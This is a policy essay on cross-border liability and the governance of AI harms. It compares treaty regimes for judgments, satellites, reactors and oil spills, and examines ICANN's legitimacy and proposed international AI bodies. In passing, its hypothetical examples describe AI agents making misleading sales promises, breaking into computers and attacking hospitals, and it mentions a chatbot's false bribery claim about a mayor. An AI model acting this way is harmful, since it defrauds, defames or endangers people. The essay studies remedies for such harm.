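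The convention has few members so far. HCCH lists the EU (except Denmark), the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Uruguay, Albania, Montenegro and Andorra. The United States signed in 2022 but had not ratified by September 2026, according to *Convention on the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. China has not signed. Of the four countries in the example, only Ireland is bound, so the convention would not help the buyer collect in Brazil.

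It would not solve every problem even if Japan and Brazil joined. A contract judgment from Tokyo would qualify if the firm should have performed the contract in Japan, unless its activities "clearly did not constitute a purposeful and substantial connection" to the country. A firm could at least argue that this exception applies if its agent chose the customers itself. For claims outside contract, the main rule covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, and only where the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country that gave the judgment. The buyer's claim over a misleading promise would fail the first condition because the loss is financial. Many other AI cases would fail the second because victims tend to sue at home over something done elsewhere.

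The convention also excludes defamation and privacy. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The convention would not have helped him enforce a judgment in California, even if Australia and the United States had both been members. It also does not cover temporary orders to freeze a defendant's assets, which a victim may need before the defendant moves or spends the money.

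National law can be more generous. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice recognises foreign judgments without a treaty if the foreign court had jurisdiction and the defendant received proper notice. The buyer could probably succeed there, but recovering a $2,000 deposit would not justify the time and the expense of translations and a Brazilian lawyer.

Arbitration often works better. More than 170 states, including all four in the example, belong to the 1958 New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce most foreign arbitration awards. A marketplace for AI agents could require every seller to agree to cheap online arbitration. This would help the buyer, but not a hospital whose records an agent had destroyed, because the hospital would have no agreement with the operator.

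### Satellites: claims between governments

Treaties on space, nuclear power and oil pollution spare victims some of these difficulties. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a space object must pay for damage the object causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, without proof of fault and with no cap. If the object damages another country's satellite in orbit, the launching state pays only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault.

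Only states can claim under the convention, so a victim has to persuade a government to act. The victim may still sue in a national court. The two governments first negotiate. If they do not settle within a year, either can call for a three-member commission, but its decision binds them only if both have agreed that it will.

The best-known claim followed the crash of Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite powered by a nuclear reactor. It broke up over northern Canada in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris across a vast area. The search and clean-up cost about C$14 million, of which Canada claimed about C$6 million. Although nobody doubted that the satellite was Soviet, the claim was not settled until 1981, when the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability.

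States could accept this arrangement in 1972 because few of them launched anything, government agencies carried out most launches, and debris on the ground is hard to deny. AI systems have thousands of private operators, and no government has shown much interest in paying for the harm all of them cause.

Orbital data centres are a partial exception, since the convention already covers them as space objects. If a Starmind satellite fell on a house in Lahore, the United States would owe Pakistan compensation. But the convention defines damage as death, injury, impaired health, or loss of or damage to property. If an AI agent on the satellite emptied a bank account in Lahore, or a fault wiped a hospital's records, the loss would probably not count. A lawyer could argue that money and data are property, but would also have to show that the space object caused the loss, and not just the software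 running on it. Such a victim would have to sue the company, so Ali's proposed rules on which law governs data in orbit would be more useful to them than the convention.

### Reactors: one defendant with insurance

Nuclear law grew out of companies' fear of being sued. Tran describes how American firms in the 1950s hesitated to build reactors because one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only part of the risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy the available private insurance and committed the federal government to covering losses beyond it. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 applied a similar approach across borders.

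Under these conventions, victims do not have to prove fault and can claim only from the reactor's operator, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. The courts of one country, normally the one where the accident happened, hear all the claims, and other member states must enforce their judgments. This spares victims abroad from having to work out, as the Japanese buyer did, which company to sue, which court to use and how to collect.

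The updated Paris system provides at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the state where the reactor stands, and €300 million from the member states together, for a total of €1.5 billion. Victims have 30 years to claim for injuries, because radiation can take decades to cause illness, but generally ten years for property damage.

This certainty has a drawback. Germany and Austria objected during the drafting that a negligent supplier would escape liability. The conventions also don't bind countries that stay out. The Soviet Union belonged to neither when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid nothing to farmers elsewhere in Europe whose produce was contaminated.

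The arrangement suits reactors because there are only a few hundred, each has a licence and a fixed address, and their owners are usually large companies. The developers of the most capable AI models are also few and rich, but the operators are not. Tran warns that many companies that use AI, especially start-ups in poorer countries, could not carry the whole risk. In the example, placing all liability on the operator would leave the buyer with a claim against a small trading firm, while placing it on the developer would make a Canadian company pay for sales it knew nothing about. It would be more sensible to make the developer liable when a model breaks into computers, and the operator liable for what its agent promises customers, although some cases would fall between the two.

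Governments could also offer the nuclear industry a cap on its liability, which it wanted before it would build plants. AI companies have gone ahead without one. They might still accept compulsory insurance in exchange for a cap if courts began to award very large sums against them.

### Oil tankers: an insurer, then a fund

The oil-pollution system began after the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. A tanker's owner is liable for oil damage without proof of fault, up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. For the largest ships, the limit is 89.77 million special drawing rights (a unit of the International Monetary Fund), or roughly $125 million. The owner of a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer, so it matters less if the owner is hard to reach, such as a shell company on another continent.

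If the insurance is not enough, an international fund raises the total to 203 million special drawing rights, or roughly $280 million. About thirty states also belong to a supplementary fund, which raises the total to 750 million, or about $1 billion. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a member state in a year pay for the funds, in proportion to the amount they receive.

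In December 1999 the Maltese-flagged tanker Erika broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. The shipowner's liability was limited to about €12.8 million, but the fund raised the total available to about €185 million. Nearly 6,000 claimants, including fishermen, hotels and local councils, received about €130 million between them. The French government and the oil company Total, which owned the cargo, agreed to wait until the other claimants had been paid.

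The fund can also pay when the ship responsible is never identified. In February 2021, tar washed up along most of Israel's coast. Investigators could not prove which vessel it came from, but the fund accepted that a tanker had probably spilled it and agreed to compensate victims. Of the schemes discussed here, this one comes closest to solving the problem of harm caused by an AI agent with no known operator.

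Governments could collect a similar levy from the AI industry, because developers and cloud companies already bill customers for access to models and servers. A 0.1% levy would raise $100 million for every $100 billion of this revenue, enough to refund 50,000 deposits of $2,000. Published models would be harder to include because a developer that gives a model away has no sales to tax, but the cloud companies that run copies of it have revenue that could be taxed.

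Checking the claims would be much harder than raising the money. An inspector can see oil on a beach, and a chemist can test where it came from. But two criminals could stage an AI fraud in which one's agent cheats the other, who then claims the loss from the fund. Even an honest victim might not know whether the seller who vanished was an AI agent or a person. The fund would do better to start with harm that outsiders can confirm, such as the shutdown of a hospital's computers.

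### Tran's doubts about pooled compensation

Tran considers whether a wider pool could compensate victims of cross-border AI harm, and sorts risks by their complexity and how quickly they require a response. Private insurance works best for simple harms with identifiable victims, and insurers at Lloyd's have begun to sell cover for AI errors. Nuclear accidents require governments to back the insurers. Financial crises and slow environmental damage are harder still to cover, because they involve so many countries and interests. AI can cause all these kinds of harm, so a scheme that suits one may not suit the others.

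Tran points to the COVID-19 vaccine programme as a precedent for compensating victims in countries with weak courts and insurers. The international bodies that supplied vaccines to poorer countries also set up a scheme to compensate people with serious side effects, without requiring them to prove that a manufacturer was at fault. Many scholars think the same approach would suit AI because fault is so hard to prove.

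Tran's main doubt is about who should pay. Vaccines protected the public in an emergency, whereas companies develop most AI for profit. If governments covered the losses, taxpayers would carry the risk while shareholders kept the gains, and companies would have less reason to be careful. Public money is easier to justify where a government uses the AI system or helped develop it.

Governments would also have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, which is harder to define than a reactor accident. A high minimum level of insurance could shut out poorer countries, and countries with little AI of their own might refuse to help pay for accidents caused by American or Chinese companies. Rivalry between the United States and China makes an agreement between them unlikely. Tran does not propose a design and expects any system to combine several methods.

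The objection about taxpayers is much weaker against a fund that the industry pays for, as oil importers pay for the international oil spill funds. The United States never joined those funds and has its own. A country could also set up a fund for AI without waiting for the United States and China. Japan, for example, could charge a levy on AI services sold in Japan and use it to compensate Japanese victims. The fund would repay the buyer's deposit and then decide whether the Brazilian firm was worth pursuing.

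## Who has the right to make the rules

A Japanese levy on AI services would get its mandate from a vote in Japan's parliament, whose members Japanese voters could later replace. The world as a whole has no such electorate, so a body that could suspend an AI agent in Brazil, Ireland or Japan would need some other basis for its authority. International bodies usually rely on the consent of states, the participation of those affected, or a duty to act as trustee for humankind.

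### Consent, participation and trusteeship

A treaty binds a state because its government agreed to it. Governments can commit whole populations, change national law to keep their promises and, in democracies, be voted out over them. The need for consent also protects small countries, since a treaty cannot bind Nauru or China without its agreement. These are good reasons to use treaties for rules that courts and police will enforce. But many governments represent their people badly, and a state that never joins a treaty is not bound by it, as the dispute over American seabed permits shows.

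At ICANN, companies, engineers, campaigners and officials make policy together. According to Jongen and Scholte (2021), in *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN*, supporters consider this approach better informed, quicker and more democratic than bargaining between governments, while opponents expect that special interests will capture it and that nobody will be accountable for the results. The best argument for governing AI this way is that the people who build and use agents know how agents fail, and that a campaigner from a dictatorship may represent its citizens better than its ambassador does.

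Trusteeship is best developed for the seabed. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed treating the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind, and UNCLOS adopted the principle. Rights to the seabed's minerals belong to humankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority must share the financial benefits fairly, with particular regard to developing countries. Trusteeship can protect people who cannot consent or attend meetings, including future generations, but those people cannot dismiss a bad trustee.

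The Authority has no royalties to share yet. Article 82 of UNCLOS sets a payment formula for a related case, in which a coastal state extracts oil or minerals from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles out. The state pays nothing for the first five years of production at a site, then 1% of the value in the sixth year, rising by one percentage point a year to 7% in the twelfth. For a site with output worth $1 billion a year, the state would owe $10 million in year six and $70 million a year from year twelve. The Authority would distribute the money among the convention's parties.

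Extending the common heritage principle to AI models would be difficult because companies make them, whereas the seabed nodules were already there. The principle fits orbits and radio frequencies better, since nobody made those and one operator's use can crowd out another's. But governments have resisted it even in space. The 1979 Moon Agreement declared the Moon's resources a common heritage, and fewer than twenty states are parties to it.

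### ICANN after American oversight

ICANN began in 1998 under agreements with the US Commerce Department, which had to approve changes to the root zone. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance made the US oversight role harder to defend, as CircleID recounts. In early 2014, the US government announced that it would hand this role to the "global multistakeholder community", and ruled out any plan that would put governments in charge. Four American states sued to stop the transfer, but a federal judge in Texas refused to block it, and the government's contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016.

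A new body, the Empowered Community, took over part of the supervision. Its five groups represent generic names, country-code names, internet addresses, individual users and governments. It can reject ICANN's budgets and bylaw changes, and it can remove directors. It can dismiss the whole board if at least four groups agree, but had never done so by the end of 2025.

In the comments below CircleID's *The Public Interest and the Root*, two veterans of internet governance disagree about how strong these powers are. John Curran, who heads the organisation that allocates internet addresses in North America, considers them real and legally enforceable. Karl Auerbach, a California lawyer and former ICANN director, doubts that an outside body can do much to overturn a board's decisions, because corporate law makes the directors responsible for them. He also thinks an injured party might not know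 whom to sue. Auerbach has some reason for suspicion, because he had to sue ICANN to see its financial records while he sat on its board. But the power to remove directors can influence a board even if nobody else can overturn its decisions.

### The .africa case

Outsiders who believe ICANN has broken its bylaws can ask for an independent review, in which arbitrators examine what the board did. An instructive case began in 2012, when two organisations applied to run a new domain ending, .africa. The applicants were DotConnectAfrica, founded by Sophia Bekele, and a South African registry backed by the African Union Commission. ICANN's rules required support from at least 60% of African governments.

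1. In April 2013 the committee of governments that advises ICANN objected to DotConnectAfrica's application, and in June the board accepted the objection.
2. DotConnectAfrica requested a review in October 2013. In July 2015 the arbitrators found that the board had violated its bylaws, partly because it had not looked into the reasons for the governments' objection.
3. ICANN resumed its evaluation of the application, then rejected it in early 2016 for lack of government support.
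4. DotConnectAfrica sued in California. ICANN gave .africa to the South African registry in February 2017, while the case was pending.
5. In 2019 the court ruled against DotConnectAfrica without deciding whether its accusations were true, and an appeal court upheld the ruling in 2021.

The court decided the last step under judicial estoppel, a doctrine that prevents a party from winning with one argument and then relying on its opposite. ICANN's application terms required applicants to give up the right to sue. DotConnectAfrica had told the arbitrators that it therefore had no other forum, and the court held it to that position. In CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, Bekele complains that, as a result, evidence of staff misconduct never reached a trial.

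Bekele has an obvious interest, but her complaint about remedies is serious. She also cites a company that won a review and an order for $235,000 in fees but still did not get the domain endings .inc, .llc and .llp. Since 2016, ICANN's bylaws have made the arbitrators' decisions binding, and a winner can ask a court to enforce them. Under these new rules, the registrar Namecheap won on transparency in a dispute over price limits, but the contracts it challenged stayed in force.

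ICANN denied DotConnectAfrica the fair procedure it had a right to. But African governments had largely chosen the other applicant, and it is hard to see why a private company should have run .africa against their wishes. A fair review could correct the procedure without changing the result.

### The sale of .org

In November 2019 the Internet Society, a non-profit, announced plans to sell the registry for .org to Ethos Capital, a new private-equity firm, for $1.135 billion. More than ten million domain names ended in .org, and many belonged to charities. ICANN had lifted the limit on .org prices a few months earlier, and charities feared that the new owner would raise fees or give in more easily to governments that wanted a critic's site removed.

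ICANN's contract gave it the right to refuse a change of control, but its board seemed hesitant to use that right. On 15 April 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, urged ICANN to reject the sale and warned that his office would take whatever action was necessary to protect Californians and the non-profit community. On 30 April the board refused consent, citing the $360 million of debt that the registry would have to carry and the change from a non-profit owner to one that served investors.

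Becerra could intervene because ICANN is a California public-benefit corporation, and the state's attorney general supervises such corporations to ensure that they serve their stated purpose. ICANN was acting as a trustee, and the attorney general's power to enforce its duties protected charities far beyond California. But the people who run a charity in Nairobi cannot vote for California's attorney general, and a future attorney general might have narrower concerns.

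Joanna Kulesza, the law professor whose article Curran and Auerbach were debating, wants ICANN to take on a trustee's duties in its own procedures. Applicants for new domain endings would have a right to a fair hearing, and an independent tribunal could order binding remedies. Governments would not take control. The proposal answers Bekele's complaint better than the Empowered Community does, because that body protects its member groups and has no duty to help an individual applicant who is mistreated.

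### What makes people trust ICANN

Jongen and Scholte measured legitimacy by asking people how much confidence they had in ICANN. Between October 2018 and July 2019 they interviewed 529 people involved in internet governance, including all 30 recent board members, 132 staff, 305 other participants in ICANN and 62 informed outsiders. A parallel survey covered 860 political and social leaders in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa, the United States and international organisations.

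| Group | Average confidence, from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high) |
|---|---|
| Staff | 3.11 |
| Board | 3.00 |
| Other participants in ICANN | 2.45 |
| Informed outsiders | 2.18 |

People further from the centre of ICANN had less confidence in it. The wider group of leaders gave it an average of 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 3, slightly ahead of the World Bank and the World Trade Organization (WTO). But half of them gave no opinion or did not know enough to have one. Leaders in South Africa and the Philippines averaged about 1.3, against 1.9 in the United States and, more surprisingly, in Russia. The researchers did not poll the general public because so few people have heard of ICANN.

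Jongen and Scholte (2022), in *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance*, then examined which views were associated with higher confidence in ICANN among the 467 insiders. Most saw large inequalities of influence, above all between people with strong and weak English and between the global North and South. Only the perceived North–South gap was associated with lower confidence. Each one-step increase in how large participants thought that gap was came with 37% lower odds of higher confidence, while each one-step increase in how accountable they thought ICANN was came with odds about 3.6 times as high. Starting from a 50% chance of higher confidence, the first change would correspond to a chance of about 39% and the second to about 78%. Belief that ICANN kept the naming system stable was also associated with higher confidence, though less strongly.

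These are correlations, so people may have judged ICANN more accountable because they already trusted it. The sample also leaves out anyone who had given up on ICANN or could never afford to attend. Still, the results suggest that an AI body would gain more trust by showing that it can correct its mistakes than by balancing representation at its meetings. But insiders who are troubled by inequality and still have confidence in the institution are unlikely to insist on ending that inequality.

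### Attendance and mandate

ICANN's critics have three substantial complaints. The first is that ICANN, as a Californian corporation, is subject to American courts. In 2014, Americans who had won court judgments against Iran over terrorist attacks tried to seize Iran's country domain, .ir, through ICANN. An appeals court in Washington refused in 2016, partly to protect other people who relied on the naming system. The outcome was sensible, but American judges had decided whether Iran would keep its domain.

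Companies also find it easier to take part. A registry can pay an employee to follow a working group for two years, whereas a consumer organisation has to find a volunteer or a grant. Global Partners Digital (2025), a group that works on human rights online, reports that developing countries similarly objected at the UN that governments and industry in the global North increasingly shape decisions affecting them.

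Lu Heng, whose company trades in internet addresses, argues in CircleID's *The Multi-Stakeholder Mirage* that turning up to a meeting does not authorise anyone to govern. A recent ICANN meeting had 2,195 participants, but its sessions averaged only 47 people in the room. ICANN's committee for individual users has fifteen members, who cannot represent billions of people. When the body that allocates addresses in Europe held a vote in May 2025, 5.3% of eligible members took part.

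Lu's figures are hard to answer, but his remedy has the same fault. He wants authority to come from network operators because they suffer from bad rules. Users suffer from them too, and operators did not elect one another. His company would also benefit from looser rules on trading addresses. Replying to the article, Pari Esfandiari accepts that participation alone does not confer legitimacy and argues that institutions must keep earning it through representation, fair procedure and accountability. ICANN's more practical defence is that it has kept one worldwide naming system running, and that the obvious alternative would give more power to governments that censor the internet.

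Governments endorsed the participatory model in December 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) states that internet governance "must continue to be global and multi-stakeholder in nature". The document made the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting open to all these groups, permanent. Some states had wanted a separate place for governments, and states compromised on a dialogue among governments that everyone else can join. No state asked for a vote, according to CircleID's *WSIS20 A Small Light of Hope in a Darkening Political Landscape*.

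The resolution gives rule-making by participation some of the consent it lacked, but less than a treaty would, because it does not bind states. The Forum can discuss ICANN's decisions but not reverse them. The review also did not settle whether ICANN works well enough. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, found that participants at ICANN's October 2025 meeting questioned whether its internal reviews changed anything and whether decisions by consensus could keep up with online fraud.

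### Whether ICANN is a model for AI

Bekele wrote her account of the .africa case to rebut Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher who she believed was promoting ICANN as a model for AI. Mok's CircleID article, *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, argues against copying ICANN. Her misunderstanding had some basis, since Mok had called ICANN a "potential model" in a 2024 post that she cited, but by March 2026 both opposed using it as a template.

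Their reasons differ. Mok thinks ICANN arose from unusual conditions: the US government was willing to let go, respected engineers were ready to take over, and domain names had to be unique. Fees from those names also pay for wide participation. AI has no similar need for a single system, since most countries want several competing ones and many want their own. Mok would keep ICANN's sharing of power with people outside government and large companies, which AI governance lacks. Bekele objects to ICANN's record and its narrow remit. She wants an AI institution that can examine staff actions as well as board decisions, hear evidence before procedural rules exclude it, and let developing countries help write the rules.

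Mok better explains why ICANN cannot be copied. Bekele offers the better test for any alternative, because a role in making the rules is of little use to someone who wins a complaint but gets no remedy. If an AI body wrongly suspended the Brazilian firm's agent, the firm would care far more about a quick appeal and compensation than about an invitation to the next consultation.

### The new bodies for AI

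None of the main international initiatives on AI has that kind of power, so none yet needs that kind of appeal.

| Initiative | Who takes part | What it can decide | What it cannot compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, serving as individuals | What to conclude from the evidence on AI's risks and benefits | Companies to provide data, or governments to act on its findings |
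| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments, with companies, researchers and civil society | What to discuss, and what its chairs report | Anyone to adopt a rule |
| Manchester Compact, proposed by Britain | The G20: 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union | Which principles its members can all accept | Members to keep their promises, or anyone else to follow them |

The General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue in August 2025 and restricted both to non-military AI. The panel must inform policy without prescribing it. A shared account of the evidence could still matter, for example by making it harder for a government to deny that agents in its territory were causing harm abroad. The Dialogue includes more people but has less to decide. In *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Global Network Initiative hopes the Dialogue can bring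 some order to the many separate AI initiatives, and complains that too many leading participants seem unfamiliar with or uninterested in the history of internet governance.

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always retain control of AI. The agreement would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026). On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, quoting a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces part of the letter.

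Burnham bases the plan on the authority of states. The prime minister wants governments, not technology companies, to take the biggest decisions, according to *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026). Yet Britain intends to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so it may be asking others to accept principles it has not made binding at home. The G20 works by consensus and leaves out most of the world's countries, though the African Union represents many of them. The Greek news site Enikos, relaying a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles.

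Bekele notes that the United States was one of 88 signatories to a declaration at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, while its delegation there rejected "global governance of AI". The two positions are compatible because the declaration was not binding. There is also a democratic argument for the American refusal, since Americans can vote out their own government but not a UN body. That argument is weaker when an American company's AI agent harms people in Japan, who cannot vote in American elections.

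### Speed, inclusion and enforcement

Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* compares four institutions and concludes that legitimacy, flexibility and enforceability often trade off against one another. In this account, adaptable bodies tend to lack the power to compel compliance, while bodies with that power become political and slow. The table takes the participants and means of enforcement from Bayer's comparison and adds an example of each institution's limits.

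| Institution | Who takes part | Means of enforcement | A limit in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN | Companies, engineers, users and governments | Contracts | Fourteen years passed between its 2012 and 2026 rounds of applications for new endings |
| IEEE, an engineers' association that sets standards | Engineers and researchers | None, since its standards are voluntary | A standard on ethical design took from 2016 to 2021 |
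| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | States | Monitoring, and referral to the UN Security Council | North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| WTO | States | Binding rulings | It has had no working appeals body since December 2019 |

The examples support Bayer only in part. IEEE cannot compel anyone but still needed five years, so giving up enforcement does not guarantee speed. ICANN can enforce its contracts and has a wide range of participants, yet it made a narrow change to its abuse rules in under a year. The WTO's nominally binding system is now much weaker because the United States blocked the appointment of appeal judges, so a losing government can appeal to a body that cannot hear the case.

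Vetoes seem to cause more delay than the number of participants does. A body can hear from hundreds of groups and still decide by a two-thirds vote, as the High Seas Treaty allows, but a single government can block even a small committee that requires unanimity. Enforcement depends more on what an institution controls than on its procedures. ICANN can punish a registry because the registry needs to be listed in the root zone of the domain name system. IEEE controls nothing comparable, so better procedures would not give it similar power over a company that ignored a standard.

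Bayer proposes an organisation that would control access to the most powerful models and deal only with catastrophic risks. States, companies, researchers and civil society would share power. Developers would register the interfaces through which customers use these models, possibly under a new top-level domain, .aiapi, and could lose their registration for breaking the rules. States could veto the basic standards but not their enforcement, and a crisis team could meet within hours. Bayer admits that operators might use unregistered interfaces. Operators could also run published models themselves. The scheme would need governments or large customers to refuse unregistered services. Because the European Union would start the organisation, China or the United States might find it harder to accept as neutral.

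Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) suggests comparing the functions that AI governance needs instead of searching for one institution to imitate. Microsoft has a stake in the outcome, but the suggestion helps with the trade-off, because different functions can run at different speeds. Governments could take two years to agree what counts as a dangerous agent, with advice from engineers and the public. A small team could then act within an hour to suspend an agent that was attacking hospitals. The suspension could lapse after fourteen days unless an independent panel confirmed it after hearing from the operator.
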